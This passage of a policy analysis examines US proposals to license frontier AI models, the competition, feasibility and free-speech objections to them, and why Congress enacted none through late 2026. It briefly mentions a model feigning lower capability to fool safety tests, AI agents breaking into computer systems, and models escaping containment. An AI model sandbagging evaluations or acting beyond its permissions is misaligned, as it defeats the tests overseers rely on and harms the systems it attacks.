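Congress could instead license only companies that are already large. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licenses for dominant platforms, defined by their users and sales. It would have exempted newcomers. But OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule based on size could miss the next company to rise from obscurity.

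A high threshold does not prevent capture and may make it more likely, because an agency with six license holders will hear mostly from those six. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would help. Publishing the reasons for each decision would also help, because outsiders could see whether a well-connected company got easier treatment.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that market concentration can weaken security, because a single flaw in one model can expose the thousands of apps that rely on it. Licensing could therefore increase this cyber risk while reducing another. They also consider the companies' lobbying for licenses a form of regulatory capture.

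A licensing rule can benefit OpenAI and still protect the public, so the companies' motives don't settle the dispute over licensing, but they are a good reason not to let OpenAI design the rule.

### Cheap training and fast followers

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object that licensing cannot be enforced for long. Malicious developers can ignore the law, so the government would have to find them by monitoring data centers. That works only while dangerous training runs are large, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image-recognition system to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open-weight language models when they wrote, could be trained for less than $1 million, on 384 chips over 60 days.

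Falcon had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/400 of the 10^26 threshold that the senators later chose.

A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a $140 million training run would cost $1 million after about nine years. If the cost halved every eight months, as MIRI thought the necessary compute did, the same fall would take less than five years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most, and that afterward too many people could afford such models for any government to police them.

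Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known academic case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). As Guha and colleagues summarize it, a developer whose model could seriously threaten public safety might need a license to release it widely, and would have to show that it met safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licensing development, because a model can be stolen, leak from a small trial release, or be used inside a company that never sells access to it. A development license might require protection against theft, a risk assessment before training and a register of incidents.

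The case for licensing can hold even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The compute used for frontier models has risen about fivefold a year, so the newest abilities appear first at a few companies, whose data centers are too large to hide. A license could govern those companies, although each ability would later spread elsewhere.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models need "only a few months" to catch up with closed ones, and Epoch AI's October figure for cyber tasks was six to seven months. Refusing to license a closed model would therefore keep its abilities from the public for about half a year, unless open-weight developers obeyed the same law. The leading open-weight model on cyber tasks was Chinese. A US licensing requirement could stop American companies from hosting it, but not people abroad from downloading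 it.

If the lag is six months and a review takes three, defenders who get access only after the review have a three-month head start. Vetted defenders who get access on the first day have the full six months. A quick review could still give software makers time to patch the flaws a new model finds, but a slow one could eliminate the license's entire benefit.

Guha and colleagues add that a license may target the wrong thing. They use "vertical misalignment" for a rule that does little to reduce the harm it is meant to address, and "horizontal misalignment" for one that reduces one harm but damages another goal, such as competition. One of their examples is an MIT class exercise in which students used chatbots to identify possible pandemic viruses within an hour. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials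 might work better than controls on language models.

That comparison used chatbots from 2023. The argument is also weaker for hacking. Making a biological virus requires a laboratory and supplies, which governments can control, but hacking requires only a computer and an internet connection. By December 2026, a model could carry out an entire break-in. The closest equivalent to controlling laboratories is patching software, which is worth doing whether or not models are licensed.

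A licensing agency would also have trouble deciding what to test. Guha and colleagues note that crash tests imitate common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell warn against simply copying drug approval, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

The FDA's experience with AI is more encouraging. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to approve plans for limited future updates so manufacturers need not reapply for each one. But a medical device has a specific purpose and known patients, which makes it easier to test than a frontier model. The Romney framework would have narrowed the testing problem by covering only four kinds of harm instead of every use of a model.

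Understanding AI noted that a model skilled at deception could pretend to be less capable than it is, which might fool even a good test. This would also undermine voluntary tests, so it is a reason to avoid relying on any test alone and gives no special reason to prefer a voluntary scheme.

The competition and feasibility objections could both be right, although they seem to conflict because a license strong enough to create a monopoly should also be strong enough to slow the spread of dangerous models. Licensing might keep a law-abiding American start-up out of the market while a foreign developer published similar weights and criminals downloaded them. This is more likely if the law sets a low threshold, the agency takes a long time to decide and other countries have no similar law.

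### Whether open release could survive

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses them. If a license requires that control, no open-weight model can qualify, even if the law never mentions open weights.

Restricting open models would have drawbacks. Guha and colleagues point out that much of what the public knows about large models comes from open ones, and that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the same lesson from decades of computer security, where secrecy has often been a poor defense. A hospital that wants to analyze patient records on its own machines also needs the model's weights, because using a model over the internet would mean sending the records elsewhere.

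Some legal scholars who defend safety laws against constitutional challenges accept part of this objection. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, examined SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have left developers free to publish models they could certify as reasonably safe, but required them to prevent dangerous uses of any other model. The article conceded that a developer probably could not do this after publishing the weights, so the bill would have restricted some open release.

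The Romney framework went further in accommodating open-source models by including a tier for low-risk models, which "could be licensed for open-source deployment," according to the text archived by AGORA. This tier could reasonably have covered a model that failed beginner hacking exercises even after testers removed its refusals, but probably not one that could take over a company's network.

Suppose, though, that equally capable weights had already been online for a year. Publishing another set would add little risk, but officials would have had trouble approving it, because the evaluation covered only a model's safeguards and anyone could remove those from the new weights. Read literally, the framework could have blocked the release of American weights long after blocking them had stopped doing any good. Congress could fix this by having officials compare an open-weight model with the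 weights already available.

The framework would thus have allowed open release in general but probably not at the frontier, where a new general-purpose model is likely to be good at hacking. Microsoft's plan was stricter because it would have confined highly capable models to licensed data centers.

*Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers, which would set how open a model may be based on its demonstrated safety and the context of its release. The principle is sensible, but as long as good tests are scarce, it could keep the weights of many harmless models closed.

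Developers could also let approved researchers study a model's weights on secure servers. This would preserve some outside scrutiny, but someone would have to choose the researchers, and the hospital would still not have its own copy.

### Publishing weights as speech

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, compared a "license to write code" to letting the government decide who may speak, in comments that BigDATAwire collected after Altman's testimony. In legal terms, the objection is that requiring a license to publish weights would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, but it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

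Both sides draw on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to share an encryption program he had written. The department refused permission for both the source code and the paper explaining it. A federal appeals court ruled that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court explicitly did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts have still followed much of its reasoning.

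*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that model weights should be treated as speech. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reasons that weights are data rather than instructions, and that the data represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose and weight that material much as an editor would, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be protected expression. Paradis argues that weights can be speech even though nobody can read them directly, since the same is true of the data in a digital image.

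If Paradis is right, a law that limits the development or release of language models must survive strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes passed this test.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even an expert cannot learn an idea by reading billions of weights. The main purpose of weights is to make a machine do something. Rozenshtein borrows an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that selling padlocks is still not speech.

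Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, just as they have a right to play video games, and a ban on weights could interfere with that right. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The government could still restrict that protest if it met intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test that requires an important reason unrelated to the message and no more limits on speech than necessary.

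Scholars who favor regulation mostly agree with Rozenshtein about weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue against First Amendment protection for them, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably deny it. Mark and Scher do expect courts to protect training algorithms, whereas Paradis thinks algorithms generally deserve less protection than weights. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects either.

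Rozenshtein has the better argument when officials refuse a license because a model can break into a network, since they are then judging what it does. Paradis would have a stronger case if a license depended on the opinions in a model's output. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that courts would probably strike down a license for generating political speech with AI. Because the Romney framework and the 2024 bill focused narrowly on weapons and hacking, they had a legal advantage over a license meant to prevent misinformation.

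A parallel dispute concerns whether what models write is protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats chatbot output as protected and says most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny, such as bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on AI-provided expert advice. Salib argues in a law review article that AI outputs are not protected speech. A licensing test that counted dangerous answers could become part of this dispute, but one that measured whether a model took control of a computer would be easier to defend as a rule about conduct.

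Even if weights are speech, a license might be lawful. Mark and Scher classify licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Romney framework described none of these, although the Administrative Procedure Act would have provided access to the courts. The 2024 bill would have been more likely to survive a legal challenge, because it set deadlines and required officials to find a risk before they could ban a model. A court that regarded weights as speech might still have thought 90 days too long.

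Regulators could also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the ruling would help a regulator who fears future misuse. They expect courts to be more receptive to evidence about biological weapons than to warnings about losing control of AI.

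Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare that a safety rule does not become unconstitutional just because it blocks a model. A state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if that stops protesters from burning effigies. In their view, a state would cross into unconstitutional conduct if it rejected every safety certification without reading it or deliberately set standards nobody could meet.

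The free-speech claim is strongest for open weights, where the safety case for prior approval is also strongest. Someone who posts weights online is more clearly a publisher than a company that sells access to a hosted model. The company looks more like a service provider, and officials can often restrict its service without stopping anyone from publishing. A law that required approval only for open weights would therefore carry more legal risk than the same rule for hosted models, and would need particularly short deadlines and clear standards.

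### How much freedom an agency would have

A licensing agency would also have to defend its reading of its own statute in court. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024).

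Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, illustrates the old Chevron rule with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy regulate "small electric motors", and the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers said anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would ask which reading was best.

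The same argument could arise over the Blumenthal–Hawley phrase "sophisticated general-purpose" models. If Congress enacted that phrase without saying who defines it, judges would ultimately decide which models are sophisticated. Bullock proposes that Congress expressly give an agency discretion to define a term such as "frontier model". The Supreme Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that a statute can delegate discretion in this way. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision.

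Two appeals court rulings from September 2025, both reported by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), show how much a statute's wording matters. The Second Circuit upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon after finding that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission some discretion. The Eighth Circuit struck down an Energy Department rule on how electric vehicles count toward fuel-economy standards because the rule exceeded the department's authority.

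*Loper Bright* would affect disputes about which models a law covers more than those about whether a model is dangerous. Under the 2024 bill, a judge would have decided whether the "total quantity" of training compute for a distilled model included the compute used to train the original. But if officials found that a model's hacking risk had not been reduced enough, the court would mainly have asked whether they had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons.

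An agency could not easily require licenses without a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authority over frontier models. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports, but they consider it a poor basis for restricting releases because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defense.

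A new law would solve this problem, but ordinary rulemaking would still be slow. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Open-weight models need less time than that to catch up on cyber tasks. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, at least for updates to technical tests.

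### What each objection would justify

If licenses mainly protect incumbents, Congress has good reason to prefer registration. Guha and colleagues suggest registering tests before running them, as researchers do with clinical trials, so that a company cannot quietly drop a test that goes badly. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after being required to register. Registration can burden small companies too if the forms are long. Registration alone also gives officials no way to stop a dangerous release, so it would need to come with a power to block releases.

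The feasibility objection would justify having no licensing regime if models spread so quickly that refusing a license achieved nothing. In that case, the government could spend its money on patching software and helping defenders. Understanding AI proposed an agency that would investigate weaknesses in power plants, pipelines and other real-world systems, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. With a lag of about six months before models spread, the power to block them is still worth having, provided officials can use it within weeks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that incident reports and third-party audits could inform the government without a much larger staff.

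Liability would be a useful addition to review for rich companies that host their models, but a weak substitute for it when a small company publishes dangerous weights. It would avoid most of licensing's problems with openness and prior restraint, because anyone could publish and the courts would act only after harm occurred. Hawley's proposed right to sue would work this way. But if a release caused $10 billion in damage and the developer had $200 million, victims could recover at most 2% of their losses from it. They would also have to show which model the attacker had used, and a foreign developer might never pay.

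The value of openness justifies leaving model weights unregulated when they add little to what people can already download. For stronger models, openness is compatible with a short waiting period before publication, during which officials could object. A law that sets a deadline and makes the government justify each refusal is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than an open-ended requirement for permission. However, an understaffed office might miss the deadline and let dangerous weights through.

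## Why Congress enacted none of them

None of the four proposals from 2023 and 2024 reached a vote, even in committee. Three never became licensing bills. The sponsors of the fourth introduced a bill 15 days before the Congress ended, but they had dropped the licensing requirement by then.

Lawmakers and companies have publicly explained some of the reasons Congress did not enact these proposals. The only evidence for the other reasons is the order of events, which can rule out an explanation but rarely proves one.

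### What became of the four proposals

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Microsoft endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework at the September 2023 hearing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had made his proposal to the same subcommittee, so both companies' ideas depended largely on what Blumenthal and Hawley did next.

The two senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but no licensing bill followed. The senators later wrote bills on narrower parts of the framework, including one in 2025 to ban AI companions for children.

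The AI testing bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy study licensing rather than require it. The department would also have to propose ways to manage artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

The Romney framework got further. On April 16, 2024, its four sponsors sent it in a letter to the Senate's AI working group, made up of Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The group had held nine private forums with more than 150 experts and was about to publish a plan for AI legislation.

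The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out on May 15, two days before the Romney group stopped taking comments on its framework. The working group's four leaders asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. On dangerous models, they encouraged companies not to release systems that "cannot meet industry standards", which would have let the industry set the standards. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Their recommendations mention neither licensing nor the Romney framework.

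The working group published only 29 days after the letter, so the omission may not mean that it rejected the framework. But it had known about licensing for much longer. Altman and Brad Smith attended its first forum on September 13, 2023, the day after Smith endorsed licenses before Blumenthal's subcommittee.

Lawyers who read the roadmap did not expect a major law soon. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) wrote in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not "even contemplate a comprehensive AI law". Mintz judged such a law unlikely in that Congress in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and wanted licenses for the most advanced models, worried that leaving the details to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to help.

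In June, Romney said that nobody in the United States had yet taken regulatory action to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He and his colleagues introduced their bill on December 19, 2024. Two days earlier, a bipartisan House task force had recommended an incremental approach that relied on existing regulators, so the bill would have faced a skeptical House even if Congress had had more time to consider it.

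AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists its introduction and no later action. The bill expired with the Congress on January 3, 2025. Its sponsors almost certainly did not expect it to pass in the two weeks that remained. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. But the next Congress began without Romney, the bill's lead sponsor, who had retired, and Republicans had taken control of the Senate.

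### No text and no natural committee

The clearest documented reason Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or 2024 is that it had no bill ready for a vote. Congress cannot enact an outline, and the four proposals produced only one bill, which came too late for a hearing.

Legislative text was necessary, but having it did not get later bills to a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had been available for more than a year by December 2026 without passing either chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

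The Romney group also took eight months to turn a short framework into a bill. Some of that time probably went into choosing an agency, since the framework had offered four options, each of which would have involved different committees. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST, the Banking Committee handles CFIUS and export controls, and the Energy Committee oversees the national laboratories. Choosing the Commerce Department did not avoid the overlap between committees, because the bill still called for borrowing staff from several other departments.

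The working group acknowledged in its roadmap that AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of "any single committee", and it sent the work back to the committees. Jurisdiction was also a problem for Blumenthal and Hawley. They wrote their framework as leaders of a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate referred their 2025 bill to the Commerce Committee.

Divided jurisdiction helps explain the slow start in 2023 and 2024, but not the later deadlock, because it should matter less once one committee takes charge. By September 2026 the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was leading the main Senate talks with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but they still could not agree on a bill.

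### Harm that lawmakers could see

In 2023 senators were mostly discussing harms that might happen. Lawmakers moved faster in 2026, after models had started causing trouble, as would be expected if the lack of visible harm had been holding Congress back.

That summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI-related stocks fell. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out.

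Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for a vote on their bill. They said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage the country's computer systems (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is fairly direct evidence that a lack of visible harm had made legislation harder to pass, since two of licensing's earliest supporters thought their colleagues had needed convincing.

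Solender notes that large bipartisan laws now most often follow crises. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades. By that standard, three months without an AI law after the September alarm is not very long. The incidents did change what lawmakers were willing to propose. A power to block models, which had been in a forgotten 2024 bill, became part of talks led by the Senate majority leader.

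### The race with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that the United States must not slow down while China catches up. If this concern explains why Congress enacted none of the proposals, opposition should be strongest to rules that can delay a model's release, and its leaders should cite China as their reason.

Trump said so in May 2026, when he refused to sign the order for a 90-day government review. In a September post, he wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He also signaled that the House would take no action before its six-week recess, which ran until after the election. A speaker can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote, so Johnson's position is a documented cause of the delay that fall.

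Fear of China explains the failure of the 2023 and 2024 proposals less well. Hawley wanted both a licensing body and tight limits on technology transfers to China. Romney's group named its bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act and wanted to keep frontier models out of foreign adversaries' hands. For these senators, competition with China was a reason to control the models. Fear of China may still have led others to oppose licensing, but the proposals died too early for opponents to make their reasons clear.

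### How OpenAI and Microsoft changed

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, almost two years after asking for a licensing agency, for a hearing about beating China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when Cruz asked how close China was, Altman replied that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that did not slow American companies down. When Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman called the idea "disastrous".

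The two hearings had different subjects, so some of the contrast comes from the questions Altman was asked. Goldman found no substantial discussion of AI safety in his 2025 testimony, whereas Altman had mentioned it dozens of times in 2023. OpenAI had also changed, as half of its staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024. But Altman had always said that licensing was meant for future models, and those models were much closer by the time he rejected the policy in his 2025 answer to Cruz.

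Brad Smith of Microsoft testified at the same hearing. Microsoft's later position is less clear than OpenAI's. Goldman's account of the hearing includes no renewed call for licenses from Smith, but that doesn't show that the company had dropped the idea. Microsoft also stayed out of the September 2026 accord, though a company might decline a voluntary agreement because it wants stronger rules, because it wants weaker ones, or for unrelated reasons.

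The companies' retreat cannot explain why licensing first failed. Altman publicly reversed his position four months after Romney's bill had expired. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft were both asking for licensing, and their support did not produce a bill. OpenAI might have lobbied differently in private, but nothing in the public record suggests that losing its support caused the early proposals to fail. The loss could have done more damage afterward, when lawmakers who opposed licensing could quote Altman, who had made the idea famous.

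By September 2026, the industry was not united against regulation. Trump complained in a post that industry leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt them.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a new plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. The plan would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before public release. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect unreleased weights.

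This proposal restored much of what Altman had wanted in 2023, including safety tests and outside audits, but left out the agency that could refuse or revoke a license. CAISI would recommend fixes but "not approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

OpenAI said that governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide the rules for AI. It also warned against giving a new institution too many duties before it had the staff and money for them, and preferred several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper. These concerns are reasonable for a young agency, but they would justify phasing in a power to block releases more than ruling it out. Leaving the release decision to the developer is also hard to reconcile with the principle that governments should be in charge.

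The company wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was "in place". In a marked-up copy of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned about the timing, because Congress can override state laws in one sentence but a working testing center takes years to build. If a law removed the state rules on the day it took effect and CAISI needed 18 months to start testing, developers would face neither state nor federal rules during that time.

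The institute also objected that "severe risk" had no definition, even though the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depended on it. CAISI would develop the missing tests later with the companies it was meant to evaluate.

### The leaked Anthropic draft

Anthropic was circulating its own bill among lawmakers when Politico published a copy on October 16, 2026. Its chief executive had told the Senate in 2023 that every new model should have to pass safety tests before release. The leaked draft instead put most of the burden on the government.

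In the system Hashim describes, independent evaluators would assess a company's models and practices, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

To stop a dangerous model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

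The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin and Hashim therefore thought it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law displacing so many state protections should at least let the federal rules evolve.

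Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

Among the critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was motivated by fear that officials would single it out for enforcement, and Hashim linked that fear to the Trump administration's treatment of the company. This is a plausible inference, and the same fear would give any company on bad terms with the White House a reason to prefer a judge to a licensing office.

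### Did executive action take the pressure off?

Presidents have acted on frontier AI several times since 2023, which may have made members of Congress feel less need to pass a law. If so, interest in legislation should have dropped after Biden's October 2023 order and risen when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

There is little evidence that Biden's order took the place of a law. Romney's group published its framework six months after the order and borrowed the order's compute threshold. In June 2024, Romney complained that nobody had restricted dangerous uses, which suggests that he did not see the order as a substitute for a law. Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their testing bill until eight months after Trump revoked the order, and FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's focus on safety.

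The September 2026 accord might have reduced the pressure on some Republicans, but it cannot have caused the standstill in the Senate talks, because Trump signed it on the same day that news of the standstill came out.

### State laws become the price of a deal

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law gives developers 30 days to report an incident and California gives them 15, California's deadline still applies under a floor but not under a ceiling.

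Preemption can't explain what happened in 2023 and 2024. States had not yet passed major laws on frontier safety, and the Romney framework did not address the subject. From 2025 onward, it shaped nearly every serious negotiation:

| Plan | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws, for ten years in the House version | No safety duties for developers |
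| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans and fines |
| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on frontier safety | Required evaluations, with no power to block |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties | Outside assessors and emergency orders |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain risks from AI models | A duty of care and a power to block |
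| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Laws on frontier AI, and the power to suspend models over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators, and a power to ask a court to block |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | No stronger laws | Evaluations and a power to block |

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Cruz championed a Senate version that used federal broadband money to pressure states. Republican governors and child-safety groups objected along with Democrats, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December 2025, Trump instead directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

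Meanwhile, California passed S.B. 53, New York passed the RAISE Act and Illinois later passed S.B. 315. Companies then had a stronger reason to want one national law, but Democrats had more to lose by agreeing to it. Republicans who wanted to override state laws and Democrats who wanted federal safety rules could in principle make a deal, but they had to agree on how strong the federal rules should be.

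Representatives Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried such a trade in June 2026 with their draft Great American AI Act. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. But the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

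Safety groups immediately criticized the plan. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return for the powers states would lose.

In July, the two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which still included preemption. Trahan's later version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte, the July bill's lead sponsor, has not signed on to the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. It seems likely that the documented pressure on Trahan led her to drop preemption and that she lost Obernolte's support as a result, but neither has publicly confirmed that sequence.

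### The Senate talks of September 2026

For about two weeks in September 2026, a federal power to block AI models looked possible. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

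Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The proposal was closer to the 2024 bill than to a license. It was also stronger than Anthropic's later draft, because officials could apparently block a model before having to defend the decision.

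Cruz emphasized biological and nuclear threats when describing the talks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main fight was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges".

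State laws were another obstacle. On September 16, a coalition asked senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards, in a letter posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the Institute for Family Studies on the right.

The House was due to meet for only one week before the November 3 election and the Senate for three, which left little time to pass a bill. Cruz had already canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Several other AI bills were in circulation, including a "kill switch" bill from Senator Kennedy, and senators did not expect any of them to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

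Everett and Gold reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that the committee could not take one up until after the election. The failure to agree is therefore documented, but the decisive disagreement is not known. It may have been over preemption, testing, or the strength of the power to block. The negotiators never published a text that would settle the question.

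### The position in early December 2026

Congress has not passed a licensing law, and the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious are far from enactment. Of these, only Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has support from both parties, with one Republican backing it.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Keeping those laws removes safety groups' main objection, but it also removes what many Republicans wanted from a deal. Cruz has said that a federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

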